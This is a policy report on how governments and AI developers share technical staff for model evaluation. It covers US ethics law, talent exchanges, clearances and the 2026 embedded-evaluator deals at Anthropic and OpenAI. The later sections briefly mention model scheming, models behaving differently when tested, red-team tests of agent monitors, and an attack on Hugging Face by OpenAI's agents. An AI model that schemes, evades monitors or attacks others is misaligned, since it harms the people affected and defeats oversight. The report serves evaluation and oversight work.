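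The ban on outside pay doesn't apply to special government employees, so a developer could lend an engineer to CAISI as a consultant for about six months of working days and keep paying her. That would be long enough for useful work, since UK AISI's deepest testing rounds take several weeks. But the conflict-of-interest rule would still apply to her, and it could keep her from working on her employer's models, which she knows best.

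A guest researcher would usually stay on her employer's payroll and work at NIST under a research agreement. She would not normally be a federal employee, so the criminal conflict-of-interest laws might not apply to her, and NIST would need to write similar limits into the agreement. She couldn't make official decisions. This arrangement would suit joint work on measurement methods better than deciding whether a model is safe to release.

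Because these routes are awkward, the Institute for Law & AI recommends either a new hiring authority for emergencies or opening the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies, with safeguards against undue influence. It also proposes a national AI reserve corps, whose members would be vetted in advance, train together and serve for short periods with job protections like those of military reservists. Advance vetting would reduce delays from security clearances, which can take longer than hiring. But a corps wouldn't make developers willing to release people, and the institute expects companies to resist lending staff in a crisis, when they need the same experts themselves.

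### Testing a model while holding its developer's shares

Section 208 of title 18 is the main conflict-of-interest rule for federal employees, including special government employees. An employee commits a crime if she takes part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. The interests of her spouse, minor children and outside employer count as hers, as do those of any organisation with which she is negotiating or has arranged a future job. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

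Suppose an engineer at an unlisted AI developer joins CAISI for a year under Schedule A. She holds $4 million in the developer's shares. Half have vested, so she owns them outright, and she will receive the other half only if she stays with the company. Three weeks after she starts, her manager asks her to test the developer's new model.

Running the test and writing up the result would be personal and substantial participation. A test of one company's model is almost certainly a particular matter, because it concerns an identifiable party. The last condition is that the result would have a direct and predictable effect on the value of her shares. A bad result could delay a launch, and the government had already restricted two Anthropic models in 2026 soon after CAISI's tests. No sensible ethics official would therefore let her argue that the condition isn't met because CAISI's tests are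 voluntary and have no legal force.

She could sell her vested shares. For a regular employee, the Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate that postpones the capital gains tax if she puts the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds. Special government employees aren't eligible. She may also have trouble selling, because unlisted companies often restrict who may buy their shares and when. She can't sell the unvested half, so she would have to give up $2 million for a year of government service.

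Her company could try to make up the loss by paying her before she leaves. Boeing did this for several employees who went to work for the government in the early 1980s. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the payments did not violate section 209 because the employees received them before their government service began. But under current ethics rules, a special payment of more than $10,000 from a former employer, made after the employee knew the government was considering her for a job, generally bars her from working on matters involving that employer for two years.

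Selling her shares also doesn't remove the conflict if the engineer has a right to return to the developer, as a secondee does. That right is an arrangement for future employment, so section 208 treats the developer's financial interest as her own, and she still can't test its model. Selling removes the conflict only for someone who has really left, and even she will normally stay off her former employer's matters for a year unless an ethics official authorises the work. Burns would have faced this limit at CAISI on anything in which Anthropic was a party.

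Recusal, or staying out of the matter, does her no harm, but it may deprive the center of much of her help. She can't test her own company's model or advise colleagues on the test, and she may have to avoid some work on rivals, because a harsh finding against one of them could help her company. Guidelines aimed at the few companies that train frontier models might also count as a particular matter. She would be left mainly with general work such as building test software.

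A researcher may need to recuse herself from work on more than one company. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety fears, still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He had no vested Anthropic shares, because he left after four months and vesting begins after six. If someone like him joined CAISI, the conflict rule would keep him from working on OpenAI's models because he still held shares in the company. The appearance rule would keep him from working on Anthropic's models for the rest of the year unless he had permission.

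A waiver is the last possibility. The official who appointed the engineer can grant one in advance and in writing, after she discloses the holding, if the interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the integrity of her work. That would be hard to argue for $4 million in one company's shares. A waiver might be reasonable for a small holding. Standing exemptions already cover some small holdings of listed shares, which could help a Google employee with a few thousand dollars in stock, but they don't cover shares in an unlisted company.

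### Limits after government service

Under the conflict rule, an engineer who starts negotiating a job with a developer has to stop working on matters that affect that developer. One worry about UK AISI's temporary hires is that they may be testing a future employer's models. The American rule partly addresses this problem, but it doesn't cover a tester who hopes for an offer and hasn't started negotiating.

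After she leaves, section 207 of the same title limits what she may say to the government on behalf of others. If she worked on the test of a particular model, she may never try to influence officials about that matter for the developer. For matters that were only under her official responsibility during her last year, the ban lasts two years. Senior staff also face a one-year ban on trying to influence their former agency for others. The pay threshold for senior status is a little under $200,000, so raising pay to attract engineers would subject more of them to the one-year ban.

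None of this prevents her from returning to a developer and training models. She could advise colleagues behind the scenes, so long as she didn't disclose confidential information or contact officials herself. Secondment might therefore still narrow the gap between safety and capability teams, since the law allows staff to return. But section 207 is poor protection against leaks, because it regulates lobbying, and an engineer who remembers a rival's training method can use it without lobbying anyone.

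The Institute for Law & AI warns that such limits can interfere with someone's career long after a brief period of service. This seems most serious for people whose jobs involve dealing with the government, such as a developer's own evaluation staff. An engineer who builds training tasks is less affected. The after-service rules therefore favour sending capability workers, although the share rules still make it expensive for them to go.

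### H.R. 9363 and S. 3952

Two bills would give the center a basis in law, and both address temporary staff. The House bill, H.R. 9363, covers rotation in more detail. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year.

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the usual hiring and pay rules, with basic pay up to the Vice President's official salary of about $290,000. Fifteen people at that rate would cost about $4.4 million a year before benefits, more than a fifth of the authorised budget. The higher pay would help attract engineers who can't live in San Francisco on an ordinary federal salary, but it wouldn't replace $2 million in forfeited shares. The bill also wouldn't change section 208.

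The bill would let the center hold "talent exchanges" with similar bodies abroad, except in countries that it defines as foreign adversaries. This would give a firmer legal basis to the exchanges that Britain and the United States promised in 2025. The provision would not cover developers, so the center could use it to bring in a tester from UK AISI but not an engineer from OpenAI.

Only the requirement for an annual report to Congress could cover companies. The Secretary would have to assess any gaps in personnel and pass on any recommendations for filling them, including through "temporary rotational assignments" from other agencies or "non-governmental entities", a term broad enough to include developers. But the clause requires only a report and creates no power to borrow staff, so a recommendation to borrow engineers from Anthropic would still be subject to the Intergovernmental Personnel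 Act's ban on companies. The clause's main value would be to make the department explain each year whether it wanted such loans and what prevented them.

The bill would also affect the center's independence, and so how much a secondee's findings would count. It would let the director decide whether to publish an evaluation, which would make an order like the one in June 2026 harder to justify. Information from developers would stay confidential unless they agreed to its release, and no government could use it to regulate them. But the director would still have no protection against dismissal, and after the Burns episode a new director would presumably think carefully before publishing something the White House disliked.

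The Senate bill, S. 3952, has a wider scope than the House bill, which mentions rotation as a way to fill gaps. One section of the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would expand the authority to hire critical technical experts, and the next provides for "certifications and audits of temporary fellows". A workable secondment law would need both rotation and checks on temporary staff, because a center that depends on borrowed staff also needs a record of who lent them and what they worked on. The Senate bill would give its center a mission of developing voluntary best practices, and conflicts of interest would be easier to manage in that work than in testing a named company's model.

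Neither bill's supporters have settled how large the center should be. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously in late June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the budget to $100 million and removing the cap on experts, then withdrew both amendments because the right numbers weren't yet clear. At a hearing in July, he repeated that the center would need close to $100 million. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Kratsios agreed that the center needed more resources. He said it should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty" but did not ask for secondees.

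The House bill was then still awaiting a floor vote. Todd Young had introduced S. 3952 on 26 February with one Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January 2027, when Democrats are due to take control, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

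## Defence, intelligence and cyber exchanges: clearance, pay and careers after return

The Pentagon and the US intelligence agencies have a simple legal way to borrow engineers from companies, which CAISI lacks. Congress has given each of them an exchange programme in which a private employer lends a technologist and keeps paying her, which removes much of the pay problem. But a lot of the work is classified, and a secondee can spend most of her term waiting for clearance.

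### Two exchange laws

*DoD employee swap program underway* (Udo, 2011) describes a small pilot in which the Defense Department swapped IT staff with companies for three months to a year. Congress later created a broader Public-Private Talent Exchange in the defence act for fiscal 2017, and the department issued its rules in July 2018. Congress passed a similar law for the intelligence agencies in December 2019.

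Both laws allow loans of employees in either direction, with the employee's consent. The table compares their terms. The full terms are in PolicyRisk's *§1599g Public-private Talent Exchange* and *§3334 Intelligence Community Public-private Talent Exchange*.

| Term | Defence exchange | Intelligence exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Three months to two years, extendable to four | Three months to two years, extendable to five |
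| Who pays a company's employee | The company | The company, though agencies may reimburse small businesses |
| May she do "inherently governmental" work? | No | Only if the head of the agency asks in writing |
| Federal ethics laws | Most apply during the loan, but the section 207 limits on former officials don't apply afterwards | Most apply during the loan, and section 207 applies afterwards |
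| Service owed afterwards by government staff | Twice the length of the loan | At least the length of the loan |
| Service owed afterwards by company staff | None | None |
| Who can end the loan early | The department or the company, at any time | The agency or the company, at any time |

The law requires the employer to keep paying the engineer, so the engineer avoids the ban on outside pay that stops a developer from topping up a salary under Schedule A. The company bears the whole cost and can't charge it directly to a federal contract. The defence law also forbids charging it indirectly.

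"Inherently governmental" work means using discretion or making value judgements on the government's behalf. The Institute for Law & AI, writing about contractors, explains that it doesn't generally include gathering information or giving advice. A secondee at the Pentagon could therefore probably run a test and advise on the result, but not decide whether the department should use the model. The defence secretary could lift this restriction by written request until 2021, when Congress removed that power.

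Neither law covers CAISI, which tests AI systems and belongs to the Commerce Department, and CAISI has no equivalent law of its own. The National Security Agency (NSA) is both a defence and an intelligence agency, so it could use either law to borrow an engineer from a company such as Google for its AI Security Center, which studies how to stop attackers from manipulating AI systems or extracting information from them.

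### Secrets and lobbying

The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025*, which became law in December 2024, raised the maximum length of intelligence exchanges from three years to five and named AI among the fields they should focus on. It also barred company employees from accessing trade secrets and proprietary information that would be commercially valuable to their own employer. The defence law already had a similar bar.

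This is a sensible rule for an agency that buys satellites, but at an AI evaluator it could leave a secondee with very little to do. Suppose OpenAI lent an engineer to a defence office that was testing unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The conflict-of-interest rule would keep her away from OpenAI's model. The bar on commercial secrets would keep her away from Anthropic's, because its details would be valuable to OpenAI. That bar might also cover the office's unpublished test questions. She could still build testing tools and work on models that anyone can download.

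Congress lifted section 207's lobbying limits for company employees returning from defence exchanges, through section 821 of the defence act for fiscal 2026. According to the *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's current name for the Defense Department, those limits had put off many experts, and removing them should bring in more. The fact sheet supports this with a story about a hypothetical engineer but gives no figures on who declined or joined. It also overstates the old limits by saying the engineer can't communicate with her old office at all for one to two years.

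The change will probably make companies keener to take part, because a returning engineer can now argue for her employer's products to the people she has just worked with. An evaluator should be wary of copying the change, because a developer's engineer could then spend a year with the testers, return to her employer and dispute their findings on its behalf.

### Few participants and little auditing

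Published participant numbers are very small. Booz Allen's *Taking Public-Private Partnership to the Next Level* describes an exchange in the first half of 2019 involving two of the consultancy's staff and two defence employees. In 2023 Congress told the Pentagon to seek exchanges on quantum technology and capped each programme at ten people.

The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works on improving the civil service, and the consultancy EY studied federal exchanges. *Trading Places* (2021) concluded that the exchanges' potential had "yet to be fully realized", partly because Congress had created so few legal routes. Two government-wide exchanges, one for IT specialists and one for executives, were inactive by then (*Trading Places Appendix 2*, 2021). The Department of Homeland Security's Loaned Executive Program, which began in 2008, had lasted longer. It takes senior people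 from companies for three months to a year, renewable for another year (*Trading Places Appendix 1*, 2021). They agree in writing to give up any claim to government pay.

The intelligence exchange started in 2023 by sending officers to space companies for three to twelve months, according to Federal News Network's *Intel agencies look to build skills through public-private talent exchange*. The first openings for company staff, announced that October, were also in space work. These short assignments suggest that the old three-year limit wasn't what held the programme back.

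Neither exchange law requires an audit by an inspector general or by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The intelligence law requires the Director of National Intelligence to check whether exchanges make the agencies more effective. The 2024 act added three annual reports to Congress, the first due in December 2025, on how agencies use the exchange and how they could use it more. It doesn't specifically require the Director to count participants or track what they did after returning. The public therefore relies mostly on accounts by the agencies and companies involved, which have an interest in praising the scheme.

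### The US Tech Force and Detachment 201

The US Tech Force is one of two newer programmes that bring in technologists without using the exchange laws. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, announced it in December 2025 and planned to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Partner companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed to consider participants for jobs when their terms ended, and could nominate their own managers to serve.

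Critics pointed out that the administration had closed 18F, an in-house team of government technologists, only months earlier. They also worried about staff from technology suppliers working inside agencies that buy from those suppliers. Officials replied that the government badly needed younger engineers and that participants would be federal employees working for the agencies. For most recruits the programme is a tour of duty rather than a secondment. A recent graduate can't tell the government much about training a frontier model but might take some understanding of government into a first job at a developer.

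The Army's Detachment 201 recruited much more senior people. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. They were to advise on technology for about 120 hours a year and could keep their jobs.

Critics objected that the four officers' companies sold technology to the military or wanted to. OpenAI received a defence contract worth up to $200 million within days of the ceremony. Some soldiers and veterans also resented the rank, which career officers usually take more than 15 years to reach. The Army answered that the four would have no part in decisions about contracts with their companies, and that it needed expertise it couldn't get if people had to resign from their jobs first.

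The Army's second point is fair, since few executives would give up a job at OpenAI to advise the government part-time. But recusal from contracts doesn't settle the first objection, because an adviser can shape what the Army thinks it needs long before anyone writes a contract. Three weeks a year is also too little time for an engineer to do the daily testing work that would teach them how evaluators think.

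### How someone gets a clearance

A company engineer who wants to work on classified projects has to go through several stages.

1. An agency, or a company that already does classified work, sponsors her. She can't apply by herself, because the sponsor has to show that a particular job needs the access.
2. The sponsor confirms that she is a US citizen. Exceptions are rare and narrow, so this excludes many of the AI researchers who work in America.
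3. She fills in a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, finances, foreign contacts and drug use. Investigators check the answers against records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview people who know her.
4. Adjudicators weigh the results against government-wide guidelines and decide whether to trust her with secrets. Foreign relatives or past drug use don't automatically rule her out, but they can slow the decision or lead to a refusal.
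5. The agency may grant interim access while the full investigation continues, if the early checks raise no concerns. Interim access often doesn't extend to the most sensitive material.
6. If she later moves to another agency, the new one should normally accept her clearance, a practice called reciprocity. It can still insist on further checks for its own programmes, such as a polygraph.

Someone with a full clearance still needs a work-related reason to see each piece of classified information. Access to "sensitive compartmented information", which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods, requires a separate approval in addition to a Top Secret clearance.

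The Institute for Law & AI estimates that a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and that Top Secret with compartmented access can take from six months to over a year. Official averages for Top Secret cases were roughly eight months in early 2025. A polygraph may add to the wait. In December 2024, Federal News Network reported an industry estimate of 30 days to 18 months for a polygraph and attributed the wait to a shortage of examiners. A wait of 18 months would be longer than a one-year secondment.

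The institute proposes paying for more investigators, using interim clearances more often and making agencies honour one another's clearance decisions. It also suggests not looking as far back into applicants' drug use, since current standards may discourage people from Silicon Valley in particular. Even with these changes, researchers who aren't citizens would need unclassified work.

### A 12-month secondment with a nine-month wait

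Suppose a developer lends an engineer to an agency for a year. If the post needs a Top Secret clearance that takes nine months to get, how useful she is will depend mainly on when she applies for it.

| Plan | Months at the agency | Months with Top Secret access |
|---|---|---|
| She applies on her first day | 12 | 3 |
| She applies on her first day and gets interim Secret access after two months | 12 | 3, after 7 with Secret access |
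| She applies on her first day and the agency extends her stay to two years | 24 | 15 |
| She applies nine months before she starts | 12 | 12 |

A secondee who applies for clearance on arrival has full access for a quarter of her stay. At the pace of UK AISI's deepest tests, she might complete one or two rounds of classified testing before going home. If every secondee applied on arrival, an agency would need four of them, starting three months apart and all paid by their employers, to have one fully cleared person at any time.

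Applying for clearance early is clearly better. The secondee keeps training models while she waits, so her knowledge is still fresh when she arrives, and a refusal means only that she did some paperwork for nothing. But the agency has to choose the person and the post nine months ahead, and the developer has to promise to release her on a date when it may be preparing a launch. Either side can cancel, so some clearance investigations would be wasted.

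An agency could instead clear people before it knows when it will need them. The institute describes "zero-hour" arrangements, in which experts go through vetting in advance and stay on call. This would suit rotation well, because an engineer who had served once could come back for a shorter spell without another long wait, provided her clearance was still usable.

Sending government staff to developers avoids most of the delay, because a company's own secrets don't normally require a government clearance. A cleared tester could spend six months at a developer and return to classified work, much as the first intelligence officers went to space companies. Capability workers would learn less about government from the tester's visit than from going themselves, but some would have worked beside a tester.

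### CAISI's classified tests

A secondee without a clearance could take part in CAISI's unclassified testing but would miss important classified work. The center's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support tests in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the center models with safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from across the government can take part. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

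An engineer without clearance could still help with the general part of such work. She might find the prompts and tools that get the most out of a model's hacking ability, while cleared colleagues test whether it can break into a replica of a real military network. But this division wastes some of her knowledge. If the model fails the classified test, her colleagues may be unable to show her the failure, and she may be the only person there who could tell that a bad setting caused it.

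### What she can tell her employer

A clearance brings a duty of secrecy that covers conversation as well as documents and continues after the secondment ends. A seconded engineer can't tell her manager anything classified, even if he also has a clearance, unless he is authorised to receive it and needs it for government work. Federal law separately forbids her to disclose other companies' trade secrets that she saw while on loan.

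An employee who returns to her company from a secondment at a government agency can pass on unclassified methods and good testing habits. She can tell colleagues that their test environments are too easy to escape from, if she learned this from unclassified work. But if a classified test showed that a model could help attack a certain kind of radar, she couldn't explain why she now wanted a particular safeguard. Her colleagues would have to take her word, or the agency would have to release a version of the finding that the company could use.

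Classified work is therefore a poor way to teach a capability team about specific dangers. It could still give the engineer lasting contacts among the testers and a better sense of how seriously governments take those dangers. An unclassified post starts sooner, and would often be the better choice if the main aim is to narrow the gap inside a developer.

### Industry 100: part-time secondment in Britain

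The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, avoids some of these difficulties by taking secondees part-time. Its Industry 100 scheme began in 2017 and is named after an early aim of bringing in 100 people from industry. Secondees typically work at the centre between one day a week and one day a month. They stay on their employers' payroll and do their normal jobs the rest of the time.

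A long wait for clearance matters less in a part-time scheme, because the engineer keeps working for her employer while she waits and the placement needn't end after a year. Developers would also find it easier to spare someone for one day a week than full time, especially from a capability team. The engineer's knowledge stays up to date, and she can use what she learns at the NCSC in her regular job the next day.

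That closeness is also the main danger, because a part-time secondee goes back to her employer every week and could take a rival's secrets with her. A full-time secondee goes back only at the end of her stay, when some of those secrets may be out of date. The NCSC can manage this risk fairly well because much of its work is helping organisations defend against shared enemies, and companies benefit from one another's warnings. An AI evaluator, however, may have to give one of several competing firms a bad report. Part-time loans would suit it for threat briefings and shared security methods, but not for testing a named company's model.

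A day a month may also be too little to change how anyone works. An engineer would spend 12 days a year with the government, fewer than the Army's reserve executives do.

### Careers after return

The exchange laws protect government employees much better than company employees. The defence programme returns its own staff to their old positions or similar ones, according to the Department of Defense's *PPTE Information Paper* (2025). The U.S. Code also requires the department to consider an exchange when it decides a service member's later assignments. An engineer on loan from a company keeps her pay and benefits during the exchange, but her chances of promotion afterwards depend on her employer.

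Losing shares should be less of a problem for someone on a statutory exchange than for someone who resigns. A person on exchange remains an employee, so their shares would normally keep vesting unless the company's plan excludes time away. The engineer in the earlier CAISI example gave up $2 million by leaving. On an exchange she would probably keep it, but she would still have a conflict of interest.

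It is much harder to tell whether an engineer who goes on an exchange would miss a promotion. Agencies and companies describe exchanges as good preparation for leadership, but they haven't published comparisons between people who went and similar colleagues who stayed. Even those comparisons would be hard to interpret, because employers may choose people for an exchange whom they already expect to promote. Frontier AI moves so fast that an engineer who spends a year away could easily lose her place on the next large training run, and managers tend to reward people who worked on the last one.

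Employers may also be reluctant to use what she learned. The Institute for Law & AI cites advice from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's lawyers, who tell staff that if they do substantial work on a matter as a special government employee, they cannot work on the same matter at the university. This is stricter than section 207, and the institute suggests that the lawyers may be over-cautious. A developer's lawyers could take the same view, in which case an engineer who had spent a year testing cyber safeguards might be barred from working on them when she returned.

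The defence exchange's exemption from section 207 removes one reason for such caution, but the laws on classified information and trade secrets still apply. Before an employee leaves on exchange, the developer and the agency could settle much of this by agreeing in writing which subjects she may work on when she returns. The developer could also promise her a comparable post in her old team. Otherwise, it might move her to government relations, where her new contacts are most valuable but the people training the models would rarely hear from her.

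## Outside evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators workspace, company devices and access to unreleased models. This is the closest arrangement in AI to an exchange of staff between developers and evaluators. But the evaluators work for private organisations rather than a government and, unlike in the defence and intelligence exchanges, people move in only one direction, from evaluator to developer.

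### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside the leading developers and named METR as a suitable choice, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risk of people losing control of AI.

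Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, and promised them access like an employee's, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Later that month, both companies and four others signed a White House accord that commits them to independent outside assessments. The accord is voluntary, so the companies can still decide most of what an evaluator sees.

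Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an evaluator would want to work inside an AI developer. Apollo, a research organisation, looks for "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developer. Outsiders used to test mostly the finished model shortly before release, when it may already have caused harm while the company's staff were using it. The risk also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which outsiders can't judge from the model alone. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

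METR had already worked with both companies on narrower terms. To review an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. In March 2026 it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents.

The developers kept some control over what METR published. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about its June tests of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Anthropic could review and edit METR's September summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text.

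### METR at Anthropic

By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Their access is roughly the same as that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The researchers can assess Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management, and METR will publish its own assessments of these and of any incidents.

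Anthropic gave up its right to block those publications. It can ask METR to remove material only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may then tell readers what kind of material is missing and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier, which Anthropic compares to regulators stationing examiners in large banks.

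These are much better terms than METR had with OpenAI in June. The right to describe what is missing matters most, because it lets readers put less trust in a reassuring conclusion when Anthropic has removed the evidence for it.

### Accenture and the evaluators' funding

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator before METR. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025.

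In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. A harsh report on Anthropic's safety could hurt a business whose success Accenture shares. Accenture could reply that firms also pay their own auditors, and that a large consultancy doesn't depend on one client. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting aren't settled yet.

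METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments. It reports raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need a developer's fees. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that it does accept free access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for use. A developer that disliked a report could stop providing these, and METR would then have trouble doing its work even with plenty of money.

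### METR's report on Anthropic's research speed

In its most prominent report on Anthropic that autumn, published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself probably caused much of the speed-up. METR had interviewed employees and received about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work began well before the embedding commitment and was separate from it.

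METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the findings harder to check. He argued that describing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks METR worried about.

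His argument is reasonable, but it would be harder to make under the embedding terms, because an explanation of why research has sped up needn't contain customer data, legal advice or details of a model's architecture. If METR's embedded team reached a similar finding, Anthropic would have to either publish more of the evidence or widen its grounds for removing evidence.

### The summer pilot at OpenAI

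OpenAI had tried embedding outside researchers before Altman made his promise. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. According to CNA, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak with some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

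METR and Redwood found several weaknesses. OpenAI later told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. They said they expected more openness in future.

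The pilot is good evidence that brief access can be useful, because two people found problems in three weeks that the company's own staff had either missed or not yet fixed. It is weaker evidence of whether anyone would learn about a problem that OpenAI wanted to hide, since readers couldn't tell what was missing.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real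 reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three warned that the dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking openly, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators.

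OpenAI's research leaders gave a very different account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what was in the letter, and insisted that the decision to fire them had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They said that many OpenAI researchers work productively with outside safety organisations, and that the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

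Neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide who is right. OpenAI wouldn't say what information the three had mishandled, and the researchers say it hadn't told them either. The company may have had good reasons that it couldn't disclose without making the breach worse. Whoever is right, the episode damages embedding, because an employee who sees a colleague lose his job after months of work with METR, and doesn't know which rule he broke, has good reason to tell evaluators as little as possible.

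### The agreements of 16 November

About six weeks later, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, each with a different job. It said they would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
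| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; possibly a broader test of its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run; the scope of the second test was still open |
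| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a longer assessment planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's agreement is probably the most ambitious. The Apollo team will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert controls, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted to subvert controls during internal use, and that any reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. If all four held up, OpenAI would have a fairly strong argument that its models weren't scheming.

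However, the limits on evidence are strict. OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because the information looks bad. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

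Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its limits as essential to the agreement. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a warning during training, and no document records it. If OpenAI won't confirm her account, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm a finding and that this weakens Apollo's conclusion. Readers would learn that a finding was missing, but not that anyone had ignored a warning.

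Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. The team can ask for more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI approved or refused.

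Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the risk from such models is a large part of the case for embedding evaluators. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will at least receive the full findings, and it can also hear complaints about access.

### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

The November agreements don't provide employee-level access. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, points out that the pilots are short, that evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still welcomes the work, because the evaluators are credible and no one forced OpenAI to invite them.

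Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, arguing that an investigation isn't independent if the company approves the investigators and decides whom they may interview. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. The three researchers who were dismissed all called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise.

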